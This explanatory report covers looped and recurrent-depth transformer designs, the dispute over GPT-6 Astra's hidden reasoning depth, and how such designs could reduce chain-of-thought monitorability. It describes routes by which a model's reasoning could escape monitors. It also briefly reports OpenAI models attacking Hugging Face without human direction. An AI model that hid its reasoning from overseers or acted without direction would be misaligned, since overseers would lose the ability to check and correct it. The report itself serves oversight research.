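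## A limit on hidden depth under pressure: looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

The limit on opaque serial depth depends on an informal understanding among AI developers that long reasoning should stay in readable text. Unlike the export controls, it has no published threshold and no government agency to enforce it. In September 2026, critics accused OpenAI of abandoning the understanding.

### The report and the reply

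The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It reported that part of Astra's architecture used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, and that this obscured some or all of the model's reasoning.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, wrote that if the report was accurate, OpenAI had apparently crossed "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who called the change "potentially reckless". Wildeford pointed out that when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out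 what had happened.

The red line was never formal, and the Frontier Model Forum's preference for designs that need a chain of thought is only advice. Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a third-hand claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique too.

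Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm and said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He also conceded that such monitoring was fragile and getting harder, for reasons he said did not depend on changes in architecture.

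Pachocki's statement confirmed a limit on depth but not the looping, which is still a matter of press reports and inference. Raschka, who writes books on how to build language models, thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but notes that an ordinary model with twice as many layers would fit the statement equally well. In October, *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* described an architectural change that lets OpenAI's models think for longer before each token, as looping does.

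### Running the same layers again

Raschka's example of a looped transformer is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 with 22 layers. After layer 22, the model's internal numbers go through all 22 layers again, so each token gets 44 layers of processing. The second pass uses the same parameters as the first.

Two passes through the looped layers take nearly twice as much arithmetic per token as one pass, and about as much as a model with 44 different layers. The immediate saving is in memory, because the looped model needs only about half as many parameters as the 44-layer one. Kahn describes looping as a way to use less computing power per prompt, but it saves computation overall only if it lets a developer train a smaller model or lets the finished model write fewer tokens.

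If the 70-billion-parameter model in the H100 example ran all its layers twice, the chip would have to read 70 GB from memory twice for every token, and a single stream would slow from 48 tokens a second to 24. The stored context would double in size, because each pass produces its own intermediate results. But an ordinary model with twice as many layers would need about 140 GB for its parameters and wouldn't fit on the chip. A limit on memory therefore gives developers a reason to loop layers, which would move more of the reasoning out of the text.

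Extra loops don't do everything that extra layers do. *The Specter Of Neuralese* compares looping to giving a mathematician more time with a problem, and adding layers to bringing in a mathematician with more training. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, that fits this comparison. Looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise, but it improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

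Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, trained looped and ordinary models on the same text and gave them the same tests. The table shows some results for their larger set of models, based on a 1.7-billion-parameter design. The simple reasoning tasks included copying words and finding a variable's final value after several assignments.

| Design | Layers each token passes through | Simple reasoning | Factual questions from memory | Maths word problems |
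|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 24 | 34.6 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| 12 layers, run once | 12 | 35.4 | 17.3 | 5.4 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 24 | 41.2 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| 12 layers, with the middle 4 run four times | 24 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 6.9 |

Both looped models beat the ordinary 24-layer model on simple reasoning with half as many layers to store. They did worse on factual questions, as expected of models with fewer parameters. They also did much worse on the word problems, where running all 12 layers twice gave a lower score than running them once. Small models do badly on word problems anyway, so these scores may not mean much for large ones. Still, the results don't show that looping improves reasoning in general.

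### How many loops are worth running

Results from published models suggest that additional loops often stop helping early, which would give developers less reason to keep adding them.

The model with the most loops is Huginn, from a 2025 paper on recurrent depth by Geiping and colleagues. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers: two at the start, four that it repeats, and two at the end. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so that whoever ran the model could choose how many to use. They tested it with up to 64:

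2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers of processing

Raschka reports that scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, largely stopped improving after about eight loops. Scores on mathematics and programming tests kept rising with more loops.

Later models have used far fewer loops. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times, which makes 192 layers of processing. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes because a third brought little improvement and made training slower and less stable. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, also uses two.

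There is good evidence that running some layers twice can reduce the compute needed for training. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper, tested models that run the middle half of their layers twice, with the rest of the design adjusted to keep arithmetic per token, parameters and stored context about the same as in an ordinary model. According to Raschka, the paper estimated that the looped version needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. Its largest models had 54 billion parameters, so the result is more relevant to a leading developer than the experiments on small models.

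*The Specter Of Neuralese* gives two reasons why developers don't simply keep looping a model until it has solved the problem. First, each extra loop uses computation that could have produced more tokens, so a fixed computation budget has a best balance between the two. Second, models learn to reason partly from text in which people work through problems, and nobody has a comparable record of unwritten reasoning to train them on.

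These are reasons to expect few loops for now. They don't rule out many loops later, because nobody has published tests of many loops in a model anywhere near Astra's size, and Huginn did keep improving on mathematics. Better training methods could also make more loops worthwhile.

### Internal state that passes from token to token

Looping a transformer's layers multiplies its depth by a fixed number, however long the text is. Other designs let depth grow with every token, which is a much bigger change.

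The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is one of these. Along with the chosen token, the model sends the internal numbers from its last layer to the next forward pass. A small learned component blends these numbers with the token and feeds the result into the first layer. The model still writes text, but its reasoning no longer has to go through that text.

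The 60-layer model in the earlier calculation had a depth of 5,160 steps, or twice that with two loops. If it passed on its internal state in this way for 10,000 tokens, even without looping, the longest unreadable chain would be roughly 10,000 forward passes, or about 52 million steps.

So far there is little evidence that this makes models much better. Raschka reports that Wang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but that its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. The researchers also didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning just as much.

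A looped model can acquire the same property less visibly, through how it stores earlier results. In most looped models, the first loop on a new token can read what the first loop stored for earlier tokens, the second loop can read what the second stored, and so on. Information therefore never moves from a later loop back to an earlier one unless the model writes it down. But separate storage for every loop takes a lot of memory, and the Huginn paper also proposed letting loops share storage.

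A September 2026 post on an AI safety forum explained how sharing storage between loops affects depth. If a model runs ten loops per token but has storage for only five, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. On the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 stored, and the chain of computation continues from there. Each new token adds about five loops to the longest chain, so after 1,000 tokens the chain is about 5,000 loops long, even though no token went through more than ten. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens in such a design.

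Developers have at least one reason to avoid sharing. When Nanbeige's team tried it, sharing halved the size of the stored context but made the model worse.

### What "within a factor of two" leaves open

Nobody outside OpenAI can quantify Pachocki's comparison, because the company has never published GPT-4's depth. *The Specter Of Neuralese* supposes for illustration that GPT-4 had 120 layers and that Astra has the equivalent of 180. It suggests that Pachocki might find this reassuring because developers had been adding layers for years without protest, and a model that reaches a given depth by looping has no more room for unreadable reasoning than one with that many separate layers.

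If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, that would not be unusual growth. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, and depth would have doubled in that time at the 22% a year that Sheffield and colleagues project for ordinary transformers. But OpenAI's best models just before Astra may be a better comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced. That would be between three and a half and five and a half years of projected growth in a single release.

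The number of loops might also rise later. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra's chain of thought would be much harder to monitor than its predecessors'. His larger worry, according to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, was that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. A developer has to train more layers to make an ordinary model deeper, but may only need to change a setting to deepen a looped one, as Huginn's adjustable loop count shows.

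Kapl and colleagues found that looping can help even a model that never looped in training. They had built the model by duplicating its middle layers during training, which left neighbouring layers fairly similar. When they repeated a middle block while running the finished model, its accuracy on some of the simple reasoning tasks as much as doubled. The effect may not carry over to other tasks or to much larger models, but it means that a developer's choices during training don't necessarily fix the model's depth.

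Pachocki also didn't define the "depth of the computation graph", but the more natural reading is the depth over a whole answer. On that reading, the factor of two rules out both a full-bandwidth design and shared storage, since either would make Astra thousands of times deeper than GPT-4 on a long text. It rules out neither if he meant the depth of processing a single token. There is no direct evidence that Astra shares storage between loops.

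The forum post looked for indirect evidence by giving models long arithmetic problems to solve without written reasoning. Each problem set the starting values of a few variables, changed them one line at a time and asked for a final value. The models had to reply with a single number, and the post checked that they had used no reasoning tokens. Astra's success rate fell to 50% on problems about four times as long as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as it did for GPT-4.

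The author then noticed that on some long but simple problems Astra could predict the result statistically without doing all the steps. Every model scored lower on new versions of the test, which used operations that make such guessing harder, but Astra still managed roughly three times as much as the others. The author said that the original result proved nothing by itself, and concluded only that depth, however OpenAI measures it, is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it out.

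A threefold lead is surprising, but hidden recurrence isn't needed to explain it. In Merrill and Sabharwal's cups experiment, small transformers could track twice as many shuffles for every 4.8 extra layers, so tripling the number of shuffles would take about eight more layers. If large models behave at all similarly, a modest increase in depth could explain Astra's lead. Better training at the same depth could also explain it. The test is a reason to ask OpenAI for more detail, but it isn't evidence that Pachocki's figure is wrong.

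### A chain of thought that reveals less

OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted in Mint's *Caution*, that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. Sheffield and colleagues describe Astra's monitorability as substantially lower than that of OpenAI's earlier models, while Raschka describes a slight decline from GPT-5.6 Sol. He says OpenAI's technical report mostly associates the decline with shorter, less informative chains of thought.

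Astra may write less down because it does more work between tokens. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Raschka offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to write about. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, needs 80% more tokens to do about as well, and he doubts that anyone would call Sol much less readable because it uses fewer.

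Raschka's comparison shows that reasoning can be short without looping. That doesn't help monitoring, though, because a monitor has less to read whatever the cause. The comparison also suggests that a limit on depth would not have prevented all of the decline in written reasoning, since a model can learn to do more in each pass without getting any deeper.

In November, Inc. Russia reported on a study by OpenAI researchers of how the company's models had changed from GPT-5 to Astra. The study found that newer models could increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The researchers linked this loss of transparency to the models' growing ability, choices of architecture, training methods and the wish to cut computing costs. Pachocki had said in September that the reasons for the decline did not depend on architecture. Both accounts could be right if the other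 causes were enough to reduce transparency and architecture reduced it further. Neither account shows how much of the drop in Astra's transparency came from extra depth.

The researchers also cautioned against assuming the worst. In separate tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors.

### Voluntary restraint and the cost of readable reasoning

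The limit conflicts with developers' commercial interests. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests. This expense and the training savings in the SMELT experiments give a developer two financial reasons to move reasoning out of the text, though neither is overwhelming.

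Outsiders can't check whether a company is resisting that pressure if it keeps its model's design secret, as OpenAI does with Astra. With an open-weight model, anyone could count the layers and look for loops in the code. Outsiders know about Astra's depth only from statements by people at OpenAI, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought and made statements similar to Pachocki's in September.

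Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety employee, Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had been raising concerns about whether AI systems would stay readable. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account. Whoever is right, employees who might tell outsiders about a future change in depth now have reason to wonder what would happen to them if they did.

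Sheffield and colleagues want developers to calculate and publish the depth of their models. They consider the largest depth a company uses in practice the most important figure, but they would also like to know the largest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well. The second figure would address Shlegeris's worry by revealing unused loops. Their method also covers the whole answer at the maximum text length, so it would immediately reveal any design that carried internal state from token to token. A company could describe an unusual component to an outside evaluator without publishing the rest of its design.

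Outsiders would still have to trust the company's published figure unless an evaluator could inspect the code. Companies would also have to update the figure often. Pachocki's statement covered the models OpenAI had in September, and by late November the company had already released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

The record of open-weight models is the best argument that the limit might last anyway. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of these models has grown little since GPT-4, with Kimi K3 as a very recent exception. Without being required to by any treaty or regulator, developers got longer serial reasoning by having models write more, which was evidently a better use of resources than adding depth.

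But they gave up little by holding back while looping was unproven at scale, and open-weight models may not reflect what the leading companies are doing in secret. If the higher estimate by Sheffield and colleagues is right, Astra would already have exceeded a limit of twice the depth of the models it replaced.
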